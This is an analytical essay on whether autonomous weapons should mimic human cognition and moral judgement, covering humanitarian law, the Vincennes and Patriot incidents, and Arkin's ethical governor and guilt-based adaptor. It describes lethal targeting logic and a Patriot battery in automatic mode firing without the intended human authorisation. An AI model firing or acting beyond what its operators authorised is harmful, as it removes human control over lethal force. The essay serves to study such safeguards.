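# Should Autonomous Military Systems Be Designed to Reproduce Human Cognition and Moral Judgement?

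## What it means to model a weapon on a human being

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A few kinds are decades old. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US Navy ships, can find an incoming missile, track it, shoot at it and check whether the shot worked, all without a sailor picking the target. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, lists the Phalanx, fire-and-forget munitions and some anti-tank mines as weapons that already have limited autonomy.

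A missile over open sea is an easy case for an autonomous weapon, because little else in the sky behaves like one and nobody is aboard. Working among people is harder. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy's research office, describes robots that would search caves, guard borders, patrol streets and eventually fight as front-line infantry. The designer of such a machine needs a design target, which is something the machine should resemble or match. A human soldier is the obvious candidate, since the machine takes over part of a soldier's job, but designers have also looked to legal codes, trained dogs, simple tools and living organisms.

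Should they aim at the soldier at all? That depends on which part of the soldier they have in mind.

### Form, thought and moral judgement

A machine might copy human form and manner, such as a face, a voice, two legs or nodding. It might copy human ways of perceiving and thinking, such as how people direct their attention or guess what a stranger is about to do. Or it might copy moral judgement, that is, deciding what one ought to do by weighing moral considerations rather than following a fixed instruction. Designers can fairly easily build a machine with some of these features and not others, although people tend to assume that they go together because they do in humans.

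Kismet, a robot head from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can respond to a person's sad face by looking sad, but it has very little of the thought or feeling that this expression suggests. The philosopher Colin Allen (2010), in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the person may credit it with empathy it does not have. This is one form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to nonhuman things or designing things to encourage this.

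LIDA, described in *Consciousness and Ethics* (Wallach, Allen and Franklin, 2011), is close to the reverse case. It is a software model of human cognition with no human body, based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory that many specialised mental processes run at once and compete for attention. In each cycle, LIDA takes in information about its surroundings and matches it against memory. Small routines then search the result for particular features, and routines with related findings form coalitions. One coalition wins, the program broadcasts its contents to the rest of the system, and an action follows. Franklin estimates five to ten cycles a second. For a driver, "check the road" wins many cycles but weakens once the road looks clear, which leaves some cycles for the radio.

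None of this makes LIDA moral. Wallach and his co-authors point out that thousands of the search routines could look for morally relevant facts, but somebody would have to write those routines. Without them, the system would still attend and remember in a recognisably human way, but it would look only for other facts, such as those about fuel and terrain.

Whether moral judgement can exist without human-like thought is more disputed. Arkin holds that a robot could respect the laws of war better than soldiers do without reproducing their full moral faculties, though "not soon and not easily". Wallach and colleagues agree for narrow settings, where a machine with few options in a closed environment may need no human capacities. But they think a machine that deals with people socially will have to draw on emotion, empathy and a theory of mind, meaning the ability to work out what someone else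 believes and wants. So moral judgement may be separable from human-like thought in a weapon that hunts submarines but not in one that patrols a market. The example at the end of this section is closer to the market patrol.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Diplomats define autonomous weapons by what they do and not by how they look, although the term "killer robot" suggests a metal soldier. The Turkish broadcaster A News explains this in its account of the treaty talks in Geneva, which states agreed in November 2026 to continue for two more years. In 2025 the draft covered weapons that "select and engage" a target without human intervention. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records a long argument over adding "identify". By December the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the group of governmental experts that drafted it,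 had all three verbs. Each added verb narrows the class slightly, because a weapon has to be able to do everything on the list.

According to an unofficial, machine-made United Nations transcript, the chair made two points that matter for designers at the group's last session in September 2026. He put on record that the description depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its makers intended it for. He also said that a weapon still meets the description when humans choose a category of target and the machine chooses the individual. If an officer tells a vehicle to attack "armed men in this valley", the vehicle, not the officer, selects the target in the relevant sense.

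"Autonomy" here has its engineering meaning. Arkin defines it in a footnote as the ability to designate and engage a target without additional human intervention once someone has assigned the task, and says he does not mean free will or moral agency. Lin and his co-authors define machine autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world without external control for extended periods, at least in some areas of operation. Because a programmer's instructions could count as external control, they exclude programmers from the definition, so a robot can be autonomous even if its software and surroundings determine everything it does. Lin and his co-authors also reject a purely technical measure, the time a system can run before it checks back with a human, because a landmine would then have infinite autonomy.

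Philosophers mean something much more demanding by autonomy. In the tradition that runs from Immanuel Kant, an autonomous person governs herself by reasons. She can consider an order, conclude that it is wrong, refuse it, and answer for the refusal. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. The Phalanx is autonomous only in the engineer's sense.

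Confusing the senses of "autonomous" can lead to two mistakes. Someone who takes "fully autonomous" to mean a free agent may blame the machine for what it does. Someone else may reason that machines have no free will, conclude that autonomous weapons are science fiction, and overlook the ones in service. Arkin, who is more optimistic about these weapons than most who write on them, insists that they have no moral agency, so a human must always bear responsibility for their use.

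### The legal rules and their human yardstick

International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Three of its duties bear directly on the choice of a target. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians as such. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack are the practical steps that support both duties: checking what the target is, choosing means and timing that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. The fullest written statement of these duties is in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Most states have joined this treaty. The United States has not, but it accepts many of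 the same rules as customary law.

Distinction is sometimes a problem of classification, such as recognising a tank. But the law also protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, through surrender, capture or incapacitating wounds, as long as they do not resume hostilities or try to escape. A person's status can change in a second, and it depends partly on what they intend.

Proportionality is harder still because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The treaty gives no way to calculate how many civilian lives a bridge is worth, and nobody has proposed a method that armies would accept. In 2000 a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague said that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh the same attack differently, and that commanders from different armies would not always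 agree in close cases either. It settled on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". Three years later, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces had shelled and sniped at Sarajevo, the tribunal based the test on a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information he had.

The law therefore compares an attack with what an imagined human being, the reasonable commander, would have decided. A court could make that comparison without asking how a machine reached its choice, so the standard alone does not establish that a lawful weapon must think like a commander. A court could also apply the test to the real commander who deployed the weapon, by asking whether it was reasonable to use it there given what the commander knew about the weapon and the place. Still, the wording about reasonable use of information concerns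 how someone decides as well as what they decide. And if no formula exists for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, an engineer has little to program from except the judgements of people who do it well. This is the best legal argument for modelling a weapon on a human, though it applies better to proportionality than to the rest of the law.

### Operational morality, functional morality and full moral agency

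Something between a landmine and a moral agent seems possible, and Allen and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, supplied the usual vocabulary for describing it in their book *Moral Machines*. They place machines along two dimensions, autonomy (what a machine has the power to do) and ethical sensitivity (what it can detect and take into account). In two of Wallach's low-end examples, reported in the university magazine Yale Scientific, a hammer has neither, while a thermostat is sensitive to temperature, though that is hardly an ethical matter, and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace.

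A machine has *operational morality* when its designers and users have made all the moral decisions in advance. This suits closed settings with few options, where the designers can foresee the situations that will arise. If engineers program a sentry gun never to fire toward the village, the engineers have made the moral decision, and the gun has no representation of villagers.

*Functional morality* means that the machine itself has some capacity to assess moral considerations and respond to them. Lin and colleagues ask whether a robot could decline to release a missile at a house because its own analysis finds far more civilians than insurgents inside. The designers would have decided that the ratio should count, but the machine would count the people in that particular house and compare the numbers. It could have acquired this disposition top-down, through an ethical theory or legal code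 translated into software, bottom-up, through training that rewarded good choices, or through a mixture of the two.

*Full moral agency* is what adult humans have, including responsibility. Allen says that he and Wallach chose the word "functional" mainly to acknowledge that a machine's capacities may fall short of this, and that they did not intend sharp distinctions. He considers it an open question whether machines will ever reach full moral agency.

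Operational morality is simpler than functional morality and makes it easier to see who is responsible, but Lin and his co-authors give three reasons to doubt that it will be enough for many robots. The machines are gaining autonomy, they will meet situations that nobody foresaw (sometimes because soldiers use them for jobs they were not built for), and complex systems respond to new inputs in ways their own engineers cannot predict. These are good reasons to expect that fixed rules will not cover every situation, but weaker reasons to build functional morality, since an army could instead keep the weapon out of places where the rules are inadequate. Lin and his co-authors partly concede this when they say that programming in the basic relevant rules will be enough at first for robots with limited tasks.

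The middle category is also hard to apply because weighing considerations is a matter of degree. A program that subtracts expected civilian deaths from a score for military value "weighs" them in a minimal sense. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether this is moral judgement or only imitates its results. The vocabulary does settle who made a given decision, which is often more useful to know.

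### The man with the rifle

Suppose an armed ground vehicle, with no crew and no working radio link, is watching a road at the edge of a contested town. Its orders allow it to attack enemy fighters. A man with a rifle walks into view. He stops, puts the rifle on the ground, and kneels beside someone lying injured.

| What the sensors record | What a human observer would probably infer |
|---|---|
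| An upright adult, and a long object in his hands whose shape matches a rifle | He is armed; he may be a fighter, a policeman or a frightened householder |
| The object stops moving at ground level, within arm's reach of him | He put it down on purpose because he needs his hands |
| A second person, horizontal, barely moving, with a dark patch on one leg | Someone is wounded and bleeding and is no danger to anyone |
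| The first person's height drops by half; his hands touch the second person's leg | He is trying to stop the bleeding, and probably cares about this person |
| Nothing further | For the moment he is not fighting; he might pick the rifle up again if something frightened him |

The right-hand column could be wrong, because the man might be stripping ammunition from a casualty or setting a trap. Software can also narrow the gap between the columns by supplying some of the inferences that the sensors do not. A current vision model, for example, could probably caption the scene as a man giving first aid. But a plausible caption does not reliably establish that someone is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, and Arkin named recognition of such people as one of the profound technical problems for robots of this kind.

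Even a perfect caption would not settle whether the man may lawfully be attacked. He is protected if he is surrendering, if he is a civilian taking no part in the fighting, or if he is an army medic, even one carrying a rifle to defend his patients. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who is unsure whether he is a civilian must presume that he is. But if he is an ordinary enemy soldier who has stopped to help a friend, the law generally still permits an attack on him, because putting down a rifle is not by itself surrender. Whichever he is, the wounded person is not a lawful target if out of the fight, but may be lying within the blast radius.

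In that last version, many soldiers would hold their fire even though the rule allows the shot, because of something about the man and what he is doing.

A designer could respond in different ways. Giving the vehicle a face or a voice would not in itself provide more information, though a spoken warning might get the man to show his intentions. A model of human thought might help the vehicle work out why he knelt. An operational rule such as "never fire at a person with empty hands" would spare him without any understanding of the situation, but it would also spare a fighter who had just dropped one weapon to reach for another. A functionally moral vehicle would have to treat the first aid as a reason to wait and weigh it against what the man might do next. Waiting is at least easier for the vehicle than for a nineteen-year-old soldier because, as Arkin observes, a robot need not protect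 itself when it is unsure of a target.

The designer could also refuse to build a machine that faces this choice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. Under that rule, the vehicle could not be ordered to hunt fighters, so it would not have to decide whether to attack the man with the bandage.

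## How human judgement fails and succeeds in war: Flight 655, Petrov and a soldier survey

The armed vehicle at the roadside would have to decide from incomplete information, perhaps in seconds. People in war routinely do this, and investigators have reconstructed a few of their decisions in unusual detail. A designer who wants to copy a soldier's judgement should look at these cases first, because the machine might make the same mistakes.

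### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and recorded their height, speed and course. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the crew's testimony did not match these recordings.

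The airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft, 27 minutes late. The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turns threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the room where the crew tracked aircraft. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas.

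The crew's misidentification of Flight 655 began with a transponder code, a number that an aircraft sends in reply to a radio query to help others identify it. The airliner sent a civil code for its whole flight. But when the ship's identification supervisor selected it at take-off, he left his equipment set to receive replies from the distance of the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards him. The equipment then displayed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty's team thought a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent it. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the ship's large display.

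Captain Will Rogers heard correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data over an internal voice circuit, began reporting that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later. By then, what the crew believed about the aircraft differed from the recordings on nearly every point.

| | The ship's recordings | What crew members reported or remembered |
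|---|---|---|
| Height at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 6,000 to 10,000 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | A civil code throughout | A military code linked to F-14s |
| Path | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles off the centre line | Leaving its route for an attack position |

One crew member remembered a height of 7,800 feet. The airliner did pass through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the plane fell toward the sea.

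Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", which means unconsciously fitting data to a story one already expects. The coordinator was certain he was watching an F-14 attack. A descent fitted that story, so he perceived one, although his screen would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats then repeated the reports without checking the readout in front of him. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

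This diagnosis was made after the fact, and the Department of Defense investigators also recorded a more ordinary possibility. The coordinator may have called out distances that his listeners took for altitudes, or he may have swapped the two numbers himself. The distance was shrinking throughout, so either mistake would have sounded like a descent.

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not decisive, since the aircraft was flying straight at the ship from a military airfield and ignoring radio warnings. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might have held his fire if he had relied on the ship's Aegis system alone. However, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the civil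 code proved little because Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civil codes too.

People nearby assessed the same aircraft more accurately. Two crew members on the frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 miles away and not in the gunfight, judged it to be a regular flight carrying pilgrims. The frigate's captain decided that it was no threat, though partly because it was not heading for his ship. Even on the Vincennes, one officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. American crews in the Gulf did not routinely mistake airliners for fighters. More than a thousand commercial flights crossed the region each week, but only two of the 150 radio challenges that the crews issued in the month before the shootdown were to airliners.

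The false report that Flight 655 was descending persisted after it was shot down. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* says that Crowe at first told the public the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor.

### Petrov and the Patriot crew

Five years earlier, on 26 September 1983, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received a false warning with much more at stake and did not believe it. He was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites when the computers reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Soviet investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

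Petrov gave his reasons in interviews years afterwards. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and radar operators had seen nothing. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been certain the alarm was false, and put the odds at about even. Nobody knows whether his superiors would have ordered a launch if he had passed the warning on, so the popular claim that he saved the world goes further than the evidence. He thought that his colleagues, whose education, unlike his, was purely military, might have reported an attack, so a system designed to copy the typical officer in that bunker might have reported one too.

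Like the coordinator on the Vincennes, Petrov was guided by his expectations. He knew roughly what a nuclear attack should look like, and this one looked wrong. But he accepted that his screen showed five launches and asked whether the screen was right, whereas the coordinator apparently reported something that his screen did not show. Designers therefore cannot prevent scenario fulfilment simply by removing expectations, because Petrov needed his expectations in order to doubt the computer.

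In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait faced a similar test and failed it. The crew destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a chain of faults:

- Patriot's computer classified objects partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, covered designs from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
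- The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, so it did not answer the battery's encrypted query.
- The battery could not use a simpler, unencrypted query as a fallback because nobody had loaded the codes.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor view of the wider airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they had been trained to act quickly and trust the system. The RAF's board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

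Trusting the computer was dangerous partly because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so most of its alarms would have been false.

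The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, is less hopeful. An Army psychologist, he had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and had warned in 1992 about relying on its automatic mode. He writes that after the Tornado was lost, commanders added a human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made them ready. Radar interference then created a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode. One fired, and its missile found and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

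Hawley blames naive trust in the system and inadequate training, but he doubts that better training would be enough. People are bad at staying alert through long uneventful periods, and he considers it unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. If he is right, assigning a person to supervise the weapon does not by itself add human judgement.

### What soldiers admitted in 2006

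The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery were trying to hit enemies, but some wrongs in war have little to do with mistaken identity. In 2006 an Army team questioned American troops in Iraq about their treatment of civilians and published the results in *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines about what they believed, what they had done and whether they would report a comrade's misconduct.

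About one in ten of the soldiers and marines surveyed admitted having hit or kicked a civilian, or damaged Iraqi property, when it was not necessary. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 percent of each group agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Fifty-five percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

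The 45 percent of soldiers who did not agree include people who were unsure, so it is an overstatement to say, as people often do, that 45 percent would stay silent. What soldiers say about a hypothetical case may also differ from what they would do if the culprit were a friend. The true share who mistreated civilians may be higher than the one in ten who admitted it, because even on an anonymous form some people will hide conduct that could end their careers. That figure counts people who admitted doing this at least once, so it does not show how often encounters with civilians ended badly. The team also concentrated on units that had seen heavy combat, so the figures do not represent all American troops in Iraq.

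Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating civilians, and those who had lost a comrade also reported more misconduct. A single survey cannot establish that anger caused the mistreatment, though it is a plausible cause. Arkin uses these findings to argue that robots, which do not get angry, could behave better than soldiers.

Armies can also try to improve their soldiers. More than a quarter of the troops said they had faced ethical situations they did not know how to respond to, which suggests that their training had gaps. Congress asked for a plan, and the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) covered battlefield ethics training and deployment length. By then, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the Army had already added more ethics to its training of junior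 leaders. A fair comparison would therefore compare a future robot with soldiers who have better training and shorter tours, rather than with the soldiers of 2006.

### Bad judgement and bad information

Much of the appeal of autonomous weapons is that they might make better decisions than people do. In *Blind Brains and Moral Machines*, the philosopher Nicholas Evans argues that building artificial intelligence by imitating the human brain, as some researchers do, is in tension with this goal because the brain is the source of the bad decisions the weapons are supposed to avoid.

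Petrov's good decision also came from a human brain, so this is more a warning against careless copying than a reason to copy nothing. Much depends on which human traits the designer copies. A program that imitates human perception need not get tired or grieve for a friend, but it could still let a strong expectation override weak evidence, because this doesn't require emotions. Whether brain-like chips would have the same tendencies is a separate question.

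Evans distinguishes errors of judgement, which are wrong decisions made on adequate information, from errors of input, which are wrong decisions caused by poor information. The soldier who kicks a harmless prisoner makes an error of judgement, since he knows what he is doing. The destruction of the Tornado was mainly an error of input, because the crew had very little to go on besides a false classification and a silent transponder. Petrov's information was just as bad, but he avoided the error by using what he knew about nuclear strategy and the satellites.

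Flight 655 is harder to classify because the two men made different kinds of error. Rogers's was largely an error of input, since he acted on false reports. The coordinator had the correct height on his screen, but if the psychiatrist's explanation is right, he misjudged it and passed his mistake on to Rogers.

The same thing can happen in an autonomous weapon that uses one program to label objects and another to decide whether to attack them. Even if the second program made no mistakes when tested with correct labels, the weapon could still shoot down an airliner that the first program had labelled a fighter.

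Evans argues that we sometimes judge people to have acted wrongly even when bad information misled them, and that we should hold autonomous weapons to the same standard. In the Vincennes case, Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare officer for failing to make sure that what he told Rogers was accurate. Crowe disagreed, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn. Evans's argument requires only that such blame is sometimes fair, and it is plausibly fair here because the officer could have checked the height by glancing at his own screen. Censuring a machine would be pointless, so in practice we would judge its design and the people answerable for it.

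Evans thinks a machine could in principle avoid errors of judgement better than humans can. Flight 655 supports him on a narrow point, since a very simple program could have compared successive heights and announced that the aircraft was climbing. But the Navy could also have gained that benefit without replacing the human. The ship's large displays could not show height as it changed, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Navy planned to modify its displays and give operators psychological tests.

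Evans treats whether a machine can handle bad information better than humans as an open design question. The machine would need a way to detect when its sensors are wrong. Patriot's software counted a missing transponder reply as a sign of a hostile missile, although a broken transponder doesn't reply either. Engineers could turn some of Petrov's doubts into programmed checks, such as requiring radar to confirm a satellite warning or flagging an attack that seems too small. But Petrov had no rule about sunlight on clouds, which caused the false warning, and such checks are much easier to write once somebody knows how the system failed.

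Doubt can also be dangerous. In 1987, a year before Flight 655, an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors, and Fogarty's team listed the memory of that attack among the influences on Rogers. Patriot crews also had reason to act fast. They faced real ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted at least eight successes in their nine engagements with them. To reduce false alarms without making crews wait, the RAF's board of inquiry suggested basing the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the known threat from Iraq. That would probably have protected the Tornado, but it would have left the battery more exposed to any missile that planners did not know Iraq had.

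## Programming the laws of war and guilt: Ronald Arkin's ethical governor

After reading about the Vincennes and the 2006 soldier survey, a designer may decide to copy the rules soldiers are supposed to follow rather than the soldiers themselves. Ronald Arkin tried this at Georgia Tech. In 2006 he proposed a project to the US Army's research office and received $300,000 over three years, which he told Communications of the ACM was far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants. He and his students surveyed opinion about lethal robots, designed a control system for one and built a prototype in simulation. Its main part is the ethical governor, a program that blocks attacks that would break the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when to use force.

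### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin claims that robots could obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, though he does not promise a perfectly ethical robot. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey these laws amid the horror of combat, even after training.

Arkin argues that a robot need not protect itself, since an army can choose to sacrifice it. Robots could also carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and could combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. They would have no anger or fear to cloud their judgement, and they need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, the tendency to interpret new information to fit existing expectations. A robot serving beside soldiers could also report their violations, and its presence might restrain them.

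These reasons are not equally strong. The last one doesn't require the robot to carry a weapon. Better sensors help only if something interprets the data correctly, and the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data. The self-protection argument is the most convincing, because it depends more on what an army is willing to lose than on a technical advance. But Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, concede that nobody can guarantee that armies will build robots to put civilians' lives before the robots' own survival.

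In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) argues that armies should not use these weapons until they cause fewer noncombatant casualties than soldiers do, and that states should ban the technology if it cannot reduce such casualties. This standard leaves open whether to count casualties per attack or in total. One attraction for armies, according to the same article, is that robots let one person do the work of many, over larger areas and around the clock. If armies therefore attacked more often, robots could kill fewer civilians per attack but more overall.

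### How the governor decides

The governor sits between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries out its actions. It checks any lethal command from the software before the command reaches the weapons. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, state the governor's task as a formal rule. If U is the set of all unethical lethal responses, then every response ρ that the robot carries out must satisfy:

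ρ ∉ U

No response may belong to U. If the control software generates one that does, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response, ∅, which means the robot does not fire.

The formula does not specify which responses are unethical, so the team wrote constraints that do. Each constraint has a plain-language explanation for the operator and a logical expression for the machine. For example, the logical expression for the constraint forbidding attacks near cultural landmarks is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". Some constraints are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Others are obligations to attack, which come only from the mission's rules of engagement.

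Another part of the software turns sensor readings, maps and orders into simple statements, for example that the target is inside a kill zone (an area where commanders have authorised attacks) or close to a hospital. Each time the control software proposes an attack, the governor updates these statements and works through a fixed procedure:

1. It proceeds only if someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and if the attack is militarily necessary.
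2. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot holds its fire and may move to get a better view.
3. It checks the prohibitions. If even one applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, it reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.
4. It checks the obligations. At least one must apply.
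5. It looks for a way to attack that keeps the expected civilian harm within a set limit. If there is none, the robot does not fire.

Leaving the first step aside, the robot may fire only if this expression is true:

I ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ P

Here *I* means that the identification is certain enough, each *F* is a prohibition that applies, each *O* is an obligation that applies, and *P* means that the robot has found a proportionate way to attack. A single prohibition therefore outweighs any number of obligations.

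The fourth step makes the governor stricter than the law. A soldier may generally attack an enemy fighter but does not have to, while Arkin's robot may attack only if its orders require it to. Arkin and colleagues argue that this helps to assign responsibility, since a human has read and accepted a specific instruction for each attack. However, the governor lacks a soldier's freedom to let an enemy go, because it has no grounds for sparing a target who passes every check.

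### Choosing a weapon

The proportionality step needs a limit on civilian harm. In the prototype, the limit depends on a rating of the target's importance, which the team calls its military necessity.

| Importance of the target | Most civilian harm the prototype accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It goes through the positions from which that weapon would work, discards those from which firing would violate a prohibition, estimates the casualties and building damage for the rest, and keeps the least harmful. If the harm is within the limit, the robot may fire. Otherwise the program tries a less effective weapon, and if it runs out of weapons, the governor blocks the attack.

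In one simulation, a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs finds an enemy convoy inside a kill zone. A hospital stands to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition initially rules out the attack, and the drone has an obligation to engage enemy convoys, so the program searches for a way to attack. According to the prototype's weapon data, a GBU-12 has a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and a Hellfire has a 20 percent chance, so the program tries the bomb first.

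One release position would damage the hospital, which is prohibited. Others would damage the apartment building and cause more harm than the convoy's importance allows. The program eventually finds a position that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permits the drone to fire despite this risk.

A Hellfire missile might have spared the taxi, since in the prototype's data it can harm noncombatants within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. But the procedure, as the team wrote it, stops at the first weapon whose expected harm is acceptable and never checks whether another would do less harm. This is hard to reconcile with the duty to choose means that spare civilians, although a commander could reply that the Hellfire, with a one-in-five chance of success, is not a real alternative.

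The result also depends on a human's rating of the convoy. If someone had rated it 1, the governor would have rejected the position that endangered the taxi. The law has no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and the prototype does not supply one. Its designers did the weighing themselves when they filled in the table, whose values they describe as purely hypothetical.

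### A number that stands for guilt

Even a careful prediction of civilian harm can be wrong. A companion program, the ethical adaptor, responds to such errors by taking weapons away from the robot. It imitates guilt, and Arkin notes in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that psychologists recognise guilt as a cause of constructive change in people. Unlike shame, guilt condemns a particular act rather than the whole person. The robot's "guilt" is a number that affects which weapons it can use, not a feeling.

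After each attack, the robot estimates the actual damage from its own sensors and from reports by people nearby. If some type of harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the guilt value rises. Criticism from operators can also raise it. To calculate the increase, the team adapted a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck of how likely a person is to feel guilty:

guilt = a(β − θ)

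β measures how bad the outcome was, and θ is a guilt threshold set for the robot before the mission. The factor a is lower for more important missions: 1 for low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The same mistake therefore produces half as much guilt on a very important mission as on a minor one.

In one simulated mission of medium importance, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm. Ground forces then find that it has killed two noncombatants, and the robot detects that it has badly damaged a building. Each noncombatant casualty counts for 1 point. Exceeding the permitted number of casualties adds 50 points for each level by which the robot underestimated them, and excessive building damage adds 25 in the same way. The robot was wrong by one level on both, and the worked example omits θ:

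0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The guilt value now exceeds the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor disables them. Less destructive weapons have higher thresholds, so the helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfire missiles. The attack again causes more civilian casualties than predicted, the guilt value reaches its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon. The helicopter can still carry out reconnaissance. A friendly casualty would have disabled every weapon immediately, because its weight is infinite.

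The robot's guilt value never falls during a mission, so the robot cannot regain its weapons by making accurate attacks. Only a human override or a review after the mission can restore them. Human guilt can ease once someone has made amends, but the robot's guilt value should not fall in the same way, because its predictions have proved unreliable and, until somebody finds out why, the next one may be wrong too.

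The weights are odd, though, because the value depends much more on prediction error than on loss of life. The two deaths contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the rest comes from predicting the harm badly. If the robot had expected the deaths and the target had been important enough to justify them, they would have added at most 1.5 points. Arkin and colleagues call the numbers arbitrary placeholders, and a designer could easily change them.

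Making the adaptor respond to the cause of an error would be harder. If the robot mistook farmers for fighters, switching to smaller weapons would not correct the mistake. The robot might also count the dead farmers as enemies and record no guilt unless someone on the ground told it otherwise. The team planned to use the review after a mission to create new prohibitions from such cases, but had not built that part.

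### Signing for the mission

The responsibility advisor is the part of the system that commanders and operators use. Before a mission, it checks an operator's authority and training. The operator then reads each obligation and any prohibition that has changed since the training. He confirms that he understands them and types his name to accept responsibility.

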